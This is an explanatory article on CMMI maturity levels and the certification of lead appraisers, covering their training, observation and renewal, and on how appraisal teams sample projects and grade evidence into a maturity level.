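# Accreditation and oversight of CMMI lead appraisers

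## Maturity levels, appraisals and the people involved

Capability Maturity Model Integration (CMMI) is a set of practices for managing an organization's work and a method for rating how well the organization follows them. The rating is a maturity level from 1 to 5. Most organizations that seek a rating write software, and they often seek it because a customer's contracts require it. The CMMI Institute, which runs the scheme, certifies the lead appraisers who head the teams that decide each level. Customers who rely on a rating therefore rely on the lead appraiser's competence and honesty, and on whoever checks both.

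CMMI rates an organization's processes rather than its products. It grew out of the US Defense Department's wish to judge software contractors. A buyer cannot inspect a program that has not been written yet, but can look at how a supplier plans, tests and tracks changes, on the theory that orderly work makes a good product more likely. An appraisal team does not test the supplier's software, so a supplier with a high maturity level can still make a bad product. The team does not grade individual employees either. The CMMI Institute's *The CMMI Appraisal Method* describes the method as concerned with how an organization carries out its processes, not with how good its personnel are.

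### The five levels

A short guide for newcomers, the CMMI Institute's *CMMI Appraisals*, describes the levels roughly as follows:

- Level 1, Initial: people get the work done, but unpredictably, and often late and over budget.
- Level 2, Managed: each project plans, measures and controls its own work.
- Level 3, Defined: standards that hold across the whole organization guide every project.
- Level 4, Quantitatively Managed: the organization sets numerical performance targets and uses data to keep its results predictable.
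- Level 5, Optimizing: the organization uses statistics to understand why results vary, and improves its processes accordingly.

People in the field call levels 4 and 5 "high maturity".

The step from level 2 to level 3 matters most in practice. Suppose a firm has five software teams. At level 2, every team estimates its work, keeps a schedule and compares progress with the plan, but each does so in its own way. If one team discovers that it always underestimates testing by a third, the other four never hear about it. At level 3, the firm has one standard way of planning, with rules for adapting it to very small or unusual projects. Teams send their estimates and actual figures to a common store, so the next team's plan draws on everybody's experience.

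A CMMI capability level rates a single practice area, a group of related practices such as planning or supplier management, on a scale that now runs from 1 to 3. The result is a profile with one entry per area, so an organization might have level 3 in planning and level 1 in supplier management. A maturity level is one number for a predefined set of practice areas, and each level includes the requirements of those below it. Excellent testing does not make up for poor planning, because an organization has to satisfy all the goals in the set to reach a level, according to a CMMI Institute introduction to the older appraisal method.

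In August 2026 the Institute launched an AI Maturity model (AIM). According to ISACA's *CMMI Institute Launches New AI Maturity AIM Model*, it includes AI-related content in all 31 practice areas and has its own lead appraiser certification. An AIM appraisal examines how an organization governs, builds and uses AI. It does not measure what any particular AI system can do, and neither do the two CMMI scales.

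### From the Defense Department to ISACA

The timeline in the CMMI Institute's *About ISACA* begins in 1987, when the Defense Department contracted Carnegie Mellon University to develop a maturity model for assessing its software contractors. The university's Software Engineering Institute (SEI), a research center funded by the Defense Department, released the first version in 1991. The SEI then worked with industry and government to combine several such models into CMMI, and released version 1.1 in 2002. Carnegie Mellon founded the CMMI Institute in 2012 to extend the model beyond software and systems engineering.

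On 1 March 2016 the CMMI Institute became a subsidiary of ISACA, a not-for-profit professional association best known for certifying information systems auditors. ISACA reached 200,000 members in November 2026, according to India Education Diary's *ISACA Reaches 200,000 Members Advancing Digital Trust and AI Governance* (2026). In a question-and-answer sheet about the change, the Institute assured customers that government agencies could continue to require CMMI in their tenders because the new owner, like the old one, was a not-for-profit. It also promised that leadership and staff would stay. The first assurance concerned only ownership, and gave buyers no particular reason to think that ratings would be as strict, or less strict, once a research university no longer backed them.

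The organization named in CMMI materials has changed since then. An older version of the CMMI Institute's home page described ISACA as the owner of the model and the licensor of the firms that sell appraisals, but the current version names the CMMI Institute as licensor. The copyright line in the CMMI Institute's *CMMI Technical Report* (2025) already reads "CMMI Institute, LLC", and its *CMMI Adoption Guidance* (2026) made the same switch in July 2026.

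This looks like a change of branding rather than ownership. In its August 2026 press release for the AI model, ISACA still calls the Institute "an ISACA enterprise", and the Institute's support desk is still on ISACA's website. So as of late 2026, ISACA owns the Institute, and the Institute, a limited liability company, owns the model and the appraisal method and runs the certifications. It is harder to tell how much freedom the subsidiary has. The CMMI Institute's *Policies*, a web page with entries as recent as September 2025, still names ISACA as the body that sets the rules on training, certification and appraisals.

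### Who does what, and who pays

Suppose a government agency, as the buyer, accepts bids only from suppliers at level 3. *Adoption Guidance* recommends this use, in which buyers can require CMMI of their suppliers, rank proposals by risk and eliminate unsuitable bidders.

When a software firm wants the contract but has no maturity level, one of its senior managers becomes the sponsor of an appraisal, providing the money and approving the objectives. The sponsor goes to a partner, a company licensed by the Institute to sell official appraisals and courses. Every lead appraiser must work under a partner's sponsorship, which is separate from the senior manager's role, and a formal appraisal cannot take place without a partner.

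The lead appraiser and the sponsor then agree on the scope, meaning which part of the firm and which practice areas the team will examine. That part of the firm is called the organizational unit. The resulting level describes only this unit, which may be much smaller than the company named on a bid. The lead appraiser also helps to pick and train the other team members and plans the work. Many team members have held a junior certificate called Associate, which the CMMI Institute is now retiring. Its *Learning Pathway Updates 2026* (2026) set 30 June 2026 as the last day for the Associate exam.

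The firm does much of the work. Its staff collect documents that show the practices in use. According to the Institute's account of the older method, a coordinator inside the firm may spend weeks of full-time effort on preparation. Interviewees spend much less time, with one to three hours in interviews and about as long in presentations. The team weighs the documents and interviews, usually checks its draft findings with the unit, and reports to the sponsor. The Institute receives a package of data, reviews the quality of appraisals, and audits some of the people who lead them.

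The firm can then let the CMMI Institute list its level on a public website, the Published Appraisal Results System (PARS). The list is incomplete because it includes only the results that appraised organizations have agreed to make public. The Institute therefore advises buyers to also ask bidders for the documents behind the rating: the disclosure statement, the final findings and the performance report.

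The organization being appraised (the sponsor) pays the partner firm that conducts the appraisal, and the partner pays the lead appraiser. The Institute licenses the partners and sells courses, exams and the method's rulebook. The buyer stands to lose most from an inflated maturity level, but pays nothing directly and has no contract with the appraiser.

*Adoption Guidance* says that lead appraisers may also work as consultants to organizations adopting CMMI, and that they can find gaps, plan improvements and assist with proposals. A partner can therefore earn money from preparing a client as well as from appraising one, within whatever limits the conflict-of-interest rules set. Clients can also hire outside consultants who have no CMMI credential, and the Institute's older home page states that ISACA does not train or vet them.

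Under this arrangement, the sponsor and the partner both benefit when the unit gets its level. The Institute's interest is more mixed because more appraisals bring it more business, but a level that every applicant receives would soon be worth little to buyers, and then to applicants.

### Four kinds of appraisal

Only some appraisals end in a rating. The CMMI Institute's *Types of CMMI Appraisals* distinguishes four:

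| Type | Smallest team, including the lead appraiser | Gives a rating? | Validity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benchmark | 4 | Yes | 3 years |
| Sustainment | 2 | Yes | 2 years |
| Action plan reappraisal | Same as the prior appraisal | Same as the prior appraisal | Same as the prior appraisal |
| Evaluation | 1 | No | Does not apply |

The benchmark appraisal is the full examination. A sustainment appraisal is a check on a unit that already has a level. It covers the whole unit but only a subset of the practice areas, and it must be finished and accepted before the old rating expires. An organization may have three sustainment appraisals in a row before it needs another benchmark. A benchmark rating lasts three years and each sustainment appraisal adds two, so a unit that uses every extension can go about nine years between full examinations while showing a valid level throughout.

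An action plan reappraisal lets a unit that narrowly missed its target try again. The unit has four months from the end of the failed appraisal to fix the problems and have the team appraise it again. Before version 2.0 of the model came out in 2018, a unit that narrowly missed its target had to repeat the entire appraisal. An evaluation appraisal is a rehearsal or a progress check, and a lead appraiser can do it alone.

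Older documents use the name SCAMPI, the Standard CMMI Appraisal Method for Process Improvement. It came in classes A, B and C, and only class A gave a rating, which was valid for up to three years. Class A corresponds to today's benchmark appraisal.

### How many appraisals

Organizations held 5,120 appraisals in 2025, up from 4,548 in 2024, according to the CMMI Institute's *CMMI Technical Report* (2026). The Institute approved 24,246 appraisals from 2020 to 2025. The report's summary of the scheme's reach lists more than 300 partners but doesn't give the number of lead appraisers. With 300 partners, the average would be about 17 appraisals per partner in 2025.

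The scheme began in American defense contracting, but China now accounts for 79.4 percent of appraised units, compared with 9.5 percent for the United States and 6.8 percent for India. Units with no more than 50 staff make up 72 percent of the total. American appraisals fell in 2025, which the Institute attributes mainly to disruption in federal contracting and a government shutdown. This suggests that much of the American demand still depends on public buyers.

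Level 3 made up 75 percent of the 2025 appraisals and level 5 another 24 percent, which leaves one percent for levels 1, 2 and 4 together. These figures do not show how mature organizations are in general, because a unit chooses its target level before a benchmark appraisal begins, prepares for that target, and has little reason to pay for a public statement that it is at level 1. The appraisal team is nearly always deciding whether the unit has reached its target level.

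### Certifying, accrediting and appraising

The CMMI scheme certifies people and appraises organizations, although companies often advertise themselves as "CMMI certified". The Institute certifies lead appraisers and instructors who have met its requirements for training, experience and examination. In an appraisal, a team examines one unit of an organization and reports a level. In accreditation, an outside organization checks whether a certifying body is competent and impartial in how it certifies people. The international standard for this check is ISO/IEC 17024.

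The SEI used to insist that it did not certify organizations, because it wrote the model and authorized the lead appraisers but did not examine the companies itself. A team's finding about one unit at one time is not a standing guarantee from the SEI. *What is an appraisal and why do I need one?* (Waina, 2003), published in a US Navy magazine, said that there was no official certifying body for CMMI appraisals and that the most anyone should claim was that a specific team, working under certain conditions, had determined a given rating. The introduction to the older method likewise warns that decisions based on a level are valid only if the criteria behind it are known, and it lists the unit, the scope, the method and the identity of the team among the things a reader needs to know.

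The distinction between appraisal and certification is less clear now than it was in 2003. The Institute counts "approved" appraisals, and a sustainment rating takes effect only after the scheme's owner accepts it. This is closer to certification than the SEI wanted, although the appraisal team still does the examining and the Institute mostly sees the paperwork.

It is unclear whether any outside body accredits the Institute's certification of lead appraisers under ISO/IEC 17024. *Adoption Guidance* names only the Institute when it explains who certifies lead appraisers, but this is weak evidence that no accreditor exists, since a guide for adopters has little reason to discuss accreditation. A buyer who cares would do best to ask the Institute for the accreditor's name. If there is none, a single organization owns the model, writes the appraisal rules, certifies lead appraisers and audits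 their work without outside oversight.

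## How a person becomes a certified lead appraiser

To become a certified lead appraiser, a candidate needs eight years of relevant work experience and a partner firm as sponsor. The candidate must also complete about 16 days of courses, pass two exams and lead one full appraisal under observation.

### Applying

The engineer has to find a partner first. The current requirements are on a web page, the CMMI Institute's *Certified CMMI® Lead Appraiser*. Applicants send in a sponsorship form, a résumé, a cover letter and a written scenario. They choose a specialization, either Development (making products) or Services, and can add further domains later. Everyone must be fluent in English, and non-native speakers should supply a TOEFL score. A committee then reviews each applicant's experience, which must include:

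- eight years in product development or service delivery, depending on the specialization
- at least three years of interpreting or applying the CMMI model in that kind of work
- a spell in a process group, on an improvement team or as an improvement coach
- one year of teaching or presenting, which may overlap with the rest
- two registered appraisals in the 24 months before the training course

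The Institute requires no appraisal experience at this stage beyond the two appraisals. They may be benchmark, sustainment or evaluation appraisals, but action plan reappraisals don't count. Evaluation appraisals give no rating, so a candidate could meet this requirement without ever having helped decide a maturity level. The current requirements page and the Institute's 2025 guide to its credentials give the period as 24 months, except for one passage in the guide that gives 48.

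### Courses and exams

The guide, the CMMI Institute's *CMMI Adoption Guide for CMMI Credentials* (2025), sets out a fixed order of courses with exams in between:

| Step | Length | What the candidate has to do |
|---|---|---|
| Building Organizational Capability (course) | 4 days | Attend throughout |
| Practitioner exam | 120 questions, 4 hours | Pass, without a proctor |
| High Maturity Concepts (course) | 1 day | Attend throughout |
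| Applying CMMI (course) | 5 days | Complete all assignments and score 75 percent overall |
| Professional exam | 120 questions, 4 hours | Pass, with a proctor |
| Lead Appraiser Training (course) | 6 days | Complete all assignments and score 75 percent overall |

The Applying CMMI course costs $5,000 and Lead Appraiser Training another $10,000. According to the Institute's guide, most candidates study the model for three to six months before taking Applying CMMI.

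The Professional exam is the first serious test, because nobody supervises the Practitioner exam. Its rules are in PC002, a policy in the CMMI Institute's *CMMI® Certification* series (2025). The questions are multiple choice, and candidates may consult the CMMI model on screen but no other material. Core practice areas account for 23 percent of the questions, Development for 23 percent and Services for 25 percent. The rest cover security and safety, suppliers, data and people. The exam therefore tests whether candidates know what good planning or supplier management looks like under the model. The content outline includes nothing on running an appraisal or weighing evidence.

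The credentials guide includes sample questions. In one, the candidate must pick which of four aims is not an objective for quality and process performance. The answer is "to achieve a specified maturity level rating", although many clients order an appraisal for that reason.

The CMMI Institute allows candidates four attempts at an exam within 12 months, under a retake policy it also publishes in Chinese as *CMMI 认证-CMMI 考试重考政策* (2025). Candidates must wait at least 30 days after the first failure and at least 90 days after each later one, and they pay the full fee every time.

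Candidates learn the appraisal method itself in Lead Appraiser Training. According to the CMMI Institute's *Lead Appraiser Training*, applications are due 12 weeks before the course, and students receive an assignment eight weeks before it. Each student works through the Method Definition Document (MDD), the rulebook for every registered appraisal, and drafts an appraisal plan for use in class exercises. Instructors remove students whose advance work is unsatisfactory. The others must attend all six days and are graded on the advance assignment, participation, a final assignment and an assessment at the end. The Institute scheduled the course for May and October 2026.

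It is unclear whether a further exam follows. The CMMI Institute's *Certification Candidates*, a page for people who have finished the course, mentions a Lead Appraiser Certification Exam, but neither the current requirements page nor the policy on the final step lists one. The exam was probably part of an earlier version of the route and has since been dropped. If so, the only written test of the appraisal method is the one in the Institute's own course.

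The exams changed in 2024, after version 3.0 of the model came out. ISACA (2024) announced new content outlines, questions to match, and new pass marks for all of them, so that people who passed would "truly have the right amount of knowledge". Outsiders have little way to check this, because ISACA's announcement gave no pass marks or pass rates, and the CMMI Institute's *Certified CMMI Practitioner Policy* (2025) now forbids publishing the pass mark for at least the Practitioner exam.

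### One appraisal under observation

After the course, the engineer is a Candidate Lead Appraiser and must lead a real appraisal for a client while an experienced person observes. The rules are in PC005, the observation policy in the CMMI Institute's *CMMI® Certification* (2025) series.

The candidate has to find a client, but the Institute finds the observer, and candidates may not ask for a particular one. The Institute must receive the request for an observer at least 90 days before the on-site work, with three possible dates and some hotel suggestions. It looks for an observer who lives near the site and speaks the language of the appraisal. If it can't find one who speaks the language, the candidate's side has to supply an interpreter. The Institute also confirms that the observer has no conflict of interest with the candidate, the partner or the organization under appraisal.

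Not every appraisal qualifies. Under PC005:

- It must be a benchmark appraisal of a single organizational unit, and must target maturity level 3 in at least one domain.
- The conduct phase, in which the team examines evidence and reaches its judgments, must last at least five days.
- In a Development appraisal, the team must look at two or more projects and one support function, with evidence for every practice in every practice area in scope. A Services appraisal can make do with one project if that project includes at least two services.
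- The team must interview at least 12 people if the unit has more than 50 full-time staff, and at least seven if it has fewer than 50.

Because small units make up most of the scheme's business, seven interviewees will often be enough.

The policy also limits the candidate's ties to the client. The candidate may not belong to the unit or have had any part in creating or using the processes that the team appraises. Someone who works elsewhere in the same company needs the Institute's permission. The appraisal's sponsor should not be in the candidate's chain of management, and the appraisal plan must document any conflicts of interest.

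The client must let the observer see its documents, or the observation can't go ahead. The policy also excludes appraisals that are "eligible for Action Plan Reappraisal". On a plain reading, a unit that narrowly misses level 3 in an observed appraisal loses the four-month second chance that other units have. That gives the client a reason to prefer an appraiser who is already certified, and the candidate a reason to pick a client that is very likely to pass.

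The observer sees the draft appraisal plan at least 30 days before the conduct phase and then follows the appraisal without joining the team. The observer mainly checks whether the candidate understands the MDD and applies it correctly, but may also ask for the unit's documents to judge how the candidate interprets a practice area. For example, a candidate might accept a project schedule as proof that a team estimates its work. That might seem reasonable to the observer during the meeting, but the schedule itself might contain dates with no estimates behind them.

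The observer also helps the candidate. PC005 describes observation as mentoring as well as confirmation of the candidate's understanding, and the CMMI Institute's credentials guide promises coaching "throughout the entire observation event". This makes sense for the client, who needs a sound result from a beginner, but it makes a pass harder to interpret. A candidate who would have made a serious mistake alone may avoid it after advice from the observer, who then has to grade a performance that he or she helped to improve.

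After the appraisal, the candidate has 30 days to submit the results. Team members and the sponsor fill in feedback forms, the partner pays the fees, and the Institute reviews the appraisal and must accept it. The observer must recommend the candidate, and the Institute's quality management staff must approve the observer's final report. The three-year certification begins only after these steps are complete.

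A candidate who performs poorly does not get the recommendation. Under the policy, only "eligible" candidates can do remedial work, which the Institute prescribes and must approve before certifying them. PC005 doesn't define eligibility, describe the remedial work or limit the number of attempts. It also doesn't cover what happens to the client's rating if the Institute accepts the appraisal but the observer thinks the candidate who led it isn't ready.

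The observation can cost more than all the courses together. The CMMI Institute's page for candidates lists a rate of $275 an hour and estimates 82 hours for a domestic observation and 90 for an international one, which comes to $22,550 or $24,750. According to the same page, the Institute has charged flat rates since 2021, plus travel for in-person observations, so the hourly figures may be out of date. If they are still roughly right, it costs more than $37,000 in fees for the engineer to become a lead appraiser, not counting the introductory courses and travel. The partner pays for the observation and can recover the money only if the new appraiser leads appraisals.

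One supervised appraisal is better evidence of competence than any multiple-choice exam, because it shows that the candidate can plan an appraisal, manage a team for a week and follow the rulebook under expert observation. But the candidate chose the client, and the client prepared for its target level, so most observed appraisals probably involve units that deserve that level or come close. A candidate can become certified without ever having told a paying client that it failed, which is the harder part of the job.

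### The extra certification for levels 4 and 5

A lead appraiser needs a second certificate, High Maturity Lead Appraiser, to lead appraisals at levels 4 and 5. The certificate dates from 2006, when the SEI still ran the scheme and the Defense Department was losing confidence in the ratings. *Improving the Integrity of the CMMI Product Suite* (2007), an article in the department magazine *Defense AT&L*, lists the complaints, including suppliers working at lower levels than they had earned, inconsistent understanding and use of the high-maturity practices, and the quality and training of appraisers.

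The SEI's quality manager for appraisals described the response at a conference that November. According to *Strengthening the Credibility of Maturity Level 4&5 Appraisals* (Hayes, 2006), applicants first filled in a long form about their experience of high-maturity appraisals, their education, their practical work with high-maturity methods, the training they had given and the appraisals they planned to lead. Those who passed this stage went on to an oral exam.

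To make the scoring of the forms consistent, the SEI had four people independently score the same ten applications. The certification team analyzed the differences in their scores statistically and rewrote the rules to leave less room for interpretation. After that, at least two people scored every application. The team set the pass mark at what Hayes called a clear dividing line in the scores.

By November 2006 the SEI had 121 applicants and had reviewed 84 of them. Another 34 were waiting for review, and the slides do not account for the remaining three. Of the 84 reviewed, 66 passed and 18 failed. The SEI invited all 18 to reapply with a more detailed set of questions tied to the scoring criteria. Thirteen appealed this way and nine passed, which brought the total to 75 of 84, or 89 percent.

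The nine appeals may have succeeded because the first form failed to draw out relevant experience, in which case the second round corrected real errors. Or applicants may have learned from the more detailed questions what the scorers wanted to read. Hayes's figures don't show which explanation is right, and they cover only the paper stage, not how many people passed the oral exam.

A group of experts helped write the questions for the oral exam and the phrases examiners should listen for in the answers. The SEI tested the exam on its own staff and on outsiders, including novices and experts, since an exam that a novice can pass is of little use. A large share of the future examiners took part in each trial and discussed the scoring in detail afterwards. They also held several "level-setting" sessions, and every examiner practiced before examining a real candidate. Hayes reported a "strong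 sense of convergence" on the scoring criteria but gave no numbers.

A year later, Hayes (2007), in *Appraisal Program Quality Report*, described the purpose of the certificate as "raising the floor, not pushing the envelope", and wanted all appraisal outcomes to rest on common criteria. Lead appraisers had to name the processes that a high-maturity client managed statistically and the business goals this served, but some of their reports left out one or the other. Hayes thought some lead appraisers did not know about the requirement.

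In 2006 the SEI measured how closely four people agreed about an application form. The current route to certification has no comparable check on candidates' ratings. Students may well work on shared examples in the training course, but the Institute lists no requirement that a candidate's ratings match those of other candidates or a reference answer. It would be fairly easy to give ten candidates the same documents and interview notes, ask each for a rating, and compare the results. Without such a test, two people can pass every exam and satisfy their observers, yet reach different levels from the same evidence. Studies of agreement between raters could show how often this happens.

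The CMMI Institute's *Certified High Maturity Lead Appraiser Certification* page lists the current requirements for high maturity. To add this certification, our engineer must have led at least five benchmark or SCAMPI A appraisals, including at least two benchmarks under version 2.0 of the model or later. The engineer must also have served on the team in at least two high-maturity benchmark appraisals and have two years of experience in a high-maturity setting within the last five years. Finally, the engineer must take a four-day course, Achieving High Maturity, in addition to the one-day course taken earlier.

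Candidates then take two exams, both of which ISACA renewed in 2024. The written exam has 120 multiple-choice questions, allows four hours and costs $500. Unlike in the Professional exam, candidates may not consult the model or their notes. According to the CMMI Institute's *High Maturity Lead Appraiser Entrance Exam*, they must take the written exam within 90 days of passing the course and pass it within a year, or apply again and repeat the course.

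Two examiners conduct the oral exam, which costs $2,500 and usually takes two to two and a half hours. They award weighted points for answers to short questions and scenarios. The topics in the CMMI Institute's *High Maturity Lead Appraiser Oral Exam* include statistics, how to explain genuine weaknesses to a sponsor, and examples of how the candidate has interpreted high-maturity evidence in past appraisals. A candidate who fails must wait six months before trying again, or a year after a second failure.

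This exam comes closest of all the exams to testing judgment, because the examiners can ask why a candidate accepted a particular piece of evidence, but they hear only the candidate's account of it. The Institute's list of steps does not include an observed appraisal at level 4 or 5. A newly certified high-maturity appraiser has led several appraisals and served on the team for at least two at these levels, but can lead their first appraisal at these levels without an observer. Since so many units seek level 5, this lack of observation affects a large part of the market.

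### Renewal

Certification lasts three years, and an appraiser can renew it any number of times. The current renewal policy, the CMMI Institute's *CMMI 认证-CMMI 主任评估师和讲师续证政策* (2025, Chinese edition), requires 120 credits in each three-year period. At least 70 must come from leading appraisals and at least 50 from further education and work for the CMMI community. Appraisers also need eight credits in each domain they want to keep.

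A full day of leading the conduct phase earns ten credits, so seven days in three years are enough for the first part. Two appraisals of the length that PC005 requires for observation would more than cover it. An appraisal counts only if the appraiser submits it within 30 days and the Institute approves it. The other 50 credits might come from two years in a CMMI working group, at 20 credits a year, and one new two-hour talk, which earns five credits an hour the first time it is given. An ordinary member of an appraisal team earns eight credits a day. An appraiser who falls short can ask for up to six more months.

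These rules require lead appraisers to stay in practice but not to retake the exam. Under PC002, people who hold only the Professional certificate must retake it every three years, while lead appraisers keep theirs by collecting renewal credits. Evaluation appraisals can count towards the credits for leading if the appraiser formally submits them, so as the policy reads, someone could renew without having led any appraisal that gave a rating. An earlier CMMI Institute policy (2016) required four credits in three years, on a different scale, and at least one appraisal that gave a rating. The Institute also checks appraisers' work in other ways, mainly by reviewing and auditing appraisals.

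An appraiser who lets the certificate expire can recover it within 12 months by retaking the Professional exam, paying the missed support fees and presenting a plan to make up the credits in the first six months. After 12 months, the appraiser must repeat the whole route, including the courses and the observation. PC011, the recertification policy in the CMMI Institute's *CMMI Certification* (2025) series, sets these rules. Under the same policy, the Institute can suspend or terminate the certificate for violations of the code of conduct. The partner can also end its sponsorship by writing to the Institute, which makes the appraiser's certification inactive even if it has years left.

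## How evidence is sampled and turned into a maturity level

The rules in the Method Definition Document (MDD) have changed considerably since 2001, but the order of work is much the same. An early edition, the Software Engineering Institute's *Standard CMMI Appraisal Method for Process Improvement (SCAMPI), Version 1.1* (2001), divides an appraisal into three phases: preparation, conduct and reporting. Near the end of the first phase, a readiness review shows whether the team has enough evidence to go ahead.

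The team determines the maturity level at the end of the conduct phase. It first grades each practice in each project it samples, a step the MDD calls characterization, and then combines the projects' grades into one grade per practice for the whole unit. Under SCAMPI, the team uses those grades to judge whether the unit satisfies each goal (a result that several practices should achieve together). It then rates each process area based on its goals, and the maturity level based on the process areas.

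Outsiders can check the older rules more easily than the current ones. The SEI released its rulebook to the public without restriction, but a year's access to the CMMI Institute's *CMMI Method Definition Document* costs $350.

### Choosing the projects

An appraisal team that stays for a week or two can't examine every project in a unit that has a hundred, so it examines a sample. *How Many Sampling Factors Does It Take…?* (Campo, 2012) traces how the SEI tightened the rules for choosing that sample. Campo, an engineer at the defense contractor Raytheon, had helped write version 1.3 of the CMMI model.

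Version 1.1 of the method had few rules on sampling. The team would "typically" have at least two projects to draw on, and the SEI advised choosing a valid sample. Version 1.2, from 2006, required a unit with more than three projects to show three examples of every project-level practice. The sample also had to cover every factor, such as location or type of project, that influenced how people worked. The SEI hoped that units would present one project in full and several others in part, spread across their different kinds of work, but according to Campo they too often presented three projects in full and nothing else. The Defense Department also had complaints about sampling.

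Version 1.3 of the method, from 2011, replaced the rule of three with a formula. The lead appraiser and the sponsor first consider five possible sampling factors: location, customer, project size, organizational structure and type of work. They keep the ones that make a real difference to how people do the work, and may add others. Projects that share the same combination of factors form a subgroup. The formula then gives the smallest number of projects that each subgroup must supply:

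minimum from a subgroup = (number of subgroups × projects in that subgroup) ÷ total number of projects

A result below 1 counts as 1, and any other result rounds to the nearest whole number.

Suppose a firm has 12 projects. Its main office maintains old software and writes new software, while a small branch office only does maintenance. If both location and type of work affect how people do their jobs, the firm has three subgroups:

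| Subgroup | Projects | Calculation | Minimum sample |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main office, maintenance | 7 | 3 × 7 ÷ 12 = 1.75 | 2 |
| Main office, new software | 4 | 3 × 4 ÷ 12 = 1.00 | 1 |
| Branch office, maintenance | 1 | 3 × 1 ÷ 12 = 0.25 | 1 |
| Whole unit | 12 | | 4 |

Before rounding, the three results add up to 3. The total always equals the number of subgroups, because the subgroups' shares of the projects add up to one. Rounding raises the total, but never to twice the number of subgroups. The sample size therefore depends on how many kinds of work the unit says it does, and hardly at all on how many projects it has. In Campo's example, a fictional company with 149 projects in five subgroups has to supply only eight, including three of the 75 in its largest subgroup. A unit with no relevant sampling factors is a single subgroup, so the formula requires one project, whether the unit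 has five or 500.

The formula makes sense if every project really works the same way, because the tenth then adds little to what the team learned from the first. But it starts from the unit's description of itself, and a level 3 appraisal is largely supposed to find out whether projects follow a common standard. The sponsor also has a reason to describe the unit as uniform, since each extra subgroup means at least one more project to prepare.

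In a second study, *SCAMPI A V1.3 MDD Usage Profile*, Campo (2012) looked at 850 published appraisals that used the new rules. In 16 percent of them, the unit had no sampling factors. Seventy percent sampled four projects or fewer. The average was 4.2 projects, compared with 4.4 under version 1.2, and the difference was not statistically significant. Units with more staff did not supply more projects.

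The samples also shrank as people got used to the formula. Appraisals averaged 3.3 subgroups and 4.8 projects in the third quarter of 2011, and 2.4 subgroups and 3.9 projects a year later. The reason isn't clear from these averages. Sponsors may have learned that fewer subgroups make an appraisal cheaper, but the decline could also have innocent causes. Campo found 50 appraisals with redundant sampling factors, which lead appraisers were right to drop, and the first units to adopt the new method may have been more complicated.

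Some of the 850 appraisals broke the rule. In 12, the team sampled fewer projects than there were subgroups, which the formula doesn't allow, and in 11, at least one subgroup had no project in the sample. A few of these may be data-entry mistakes, since the SEI's software required lead appraisers to enter a sampling factor even when none applied. Still, all of them were on the SEI's public list of results.

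The formula also did not specify which projects a subgroup would supply. Campo advised considering how far along each project was, whether a customer review would clash with the appraisal, and whether any of the work was classified. These are good practical reasons, but a unit could also choose the projects it was proudest of.

### How much each project has to show

A project in the sample did not necessarily get a full examination. Version 1.3 had three coverage rules for the projects in each subgroup:

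- At least one project had to supply both documents and statements from staff for every process area that the subgroup's projects carry out.
- At least half of the sampled projects had to supply both kinds of evidence for at least one process area.
- All the sampled projects had to supply at least one kind of evidence for at least one process area.

In the firm with 12 projects, the main office contributes two maintenance projects to the sample. The first must supply all the required evidence. Because that project is already half of the subgroup's sample, the second could supply documents for only one process area, such as its project plans. In Campo's fictional company, five of the eight sampled projects supply all the required evidence and the other three supply much less.

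Separate rules applied to support functions, meaning groups such as quality assurance that serve many projects. Each had to supply both kinds of evidence for its own process areas and show that it had done work for at least one sampled project in every subgroup. If a unit had two quality assurance groups, both had to take part. Requirements were also somewhat lighter for standardized work. If all projects planned the same way, the team could treat several subgroups as one for planning.

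The first coverage rule mentioned only the process areas that a subgroup's projects "implemented", and some lead appraisers used that wording as a loophole. According to the CMMI Institute's *Coverage Rule 1 for Basic Units*, a growing number were leaving out areas such as requirements development, on the grounds that the customer supplied the requirements. The Institute called this unacceptable. For a maturity level, only supplier agreement management could be "not applicable".

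The Institute responded by excluding such projects from the organizational unit. This makes the rating more reliable, because it no longer covers work that the team could not fully appraise. But the firm can still get its level, and a buyer who doesn't read the description of the unit won't know that the level excludes some of the firm's projects, perhaps the kind the buyer wants.

### Artifacts and affirmations

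The MDD calls these documents and statements objective evidence. An artifact is a tangible product or trace of the work, such as a plan, a test procedure or meeting minutes. An affirmation is a spoken or written statement by someone who does the work, confirming that a practice is or isn't in use. Under version 1.3, an affirmation counts only if it comes from an exchange the team controls, such as an interview. A manager's speech about how well the developers plan would not qualify.

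Documents and interviews each make up for a weakness in the other. A consultant can write a risk register in an afternoon, and it may look just like one that a project has used for a year. If the team asks the project manager which risk worried her most in March and what she did about it, her answers soon reveal the difference. People can also describe a procedure fluently because they learned it in a training course the week before, so the team also needs the dated minutes, estimates or test results that the procedure should have produced.

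Under version 1.3, an artifact created after the conduct phase began could not be the only proof of a practice. The current method has a similar rule. According to the CMMI Institute's *Appraising the Supporting Implementation Capability Area* (2020), artifacts and affirmations must agree with each other and show work finished before the appraisal, so a promise to follow the process in future doesn't count.

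Up to version 1.2, SCAMPI also distinguished direct artifacts, which a practice is meant to produce, from indirect artifacts, which are side effects. For the practice of estimating work, the estimate is a direct artifact, and minutes of a meeting where people discussed it are an indirect one. Every practice needed a direct artifact plus either an indirect artifact or an affirmation. To stop teams from relying on documents alone, another rule set a minimum for interviews. For each goal, the interviews had to cover every practice in one project and one practice in every project, or half of all combinations of practice and project.

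Version 1.3 merged direct and indirect artifacts into one category. Campo welcomed the end of "direct vs. indirect evidence quarreling", understandably, since meeting minutes can be a side effect of one practice and the main product of another. Version 1.3 also replaced the interview minimums with the coverage rules.

### Grading a practice

The version 1.2 rules for grading one practice in one project appear in an appendix to Integrated System Diagnostics' *Appraisal Report* (2011), which describes an appraisal of a software project in California:

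| Grade | Direct artifacts | Other evidence | Weaknesses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully implemented | Adequate | At least one indirect artifact or affirmation | None |
| Largely implemented | Adequate | At least one indirect artifact or affirmation | One or more |
| Partially implemented | Missing or inadequate | Some, suggesting that parts of the practice are in place | One or more |
| Partially implemented (second route) | Adequate | None | One or more |
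| Not implemented | Missing or inadequate | None | One or more |

A fifth grade, "not yet", is for projects that haven't reached the stage where the practice applies. For example, a project still collecting requirements would get "not yet" for a testing practice.

The table shows why one kind of evidence was not enough. A practice could be graded "partially implemented" if it had a perfect document with nothing to support it, or convincing interviews but no document. The line between "largely" and "partially" matters much more than the line between "fully" and "largely", because a practice graded below "largely" keeps the organization from reaching the level. "Fully" and "largely" differ only in whether the team records a weakness.

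Next, the team combines the projects' grades. The Software Engineering Institute's *CERT Resilience Management Model Capability Appraisal Method (CAM) Version 1.1* (2011), an adaptation of SCAMPI 1.2 for rating how well organizations cope with disruption, keeps this as a separate step with its own rules. In ordinary cases under SCAMPI, if every project has the same grade, the unit gets that grade. If the projects are a mixture of fully and largely implemented, the unit gets "largely".

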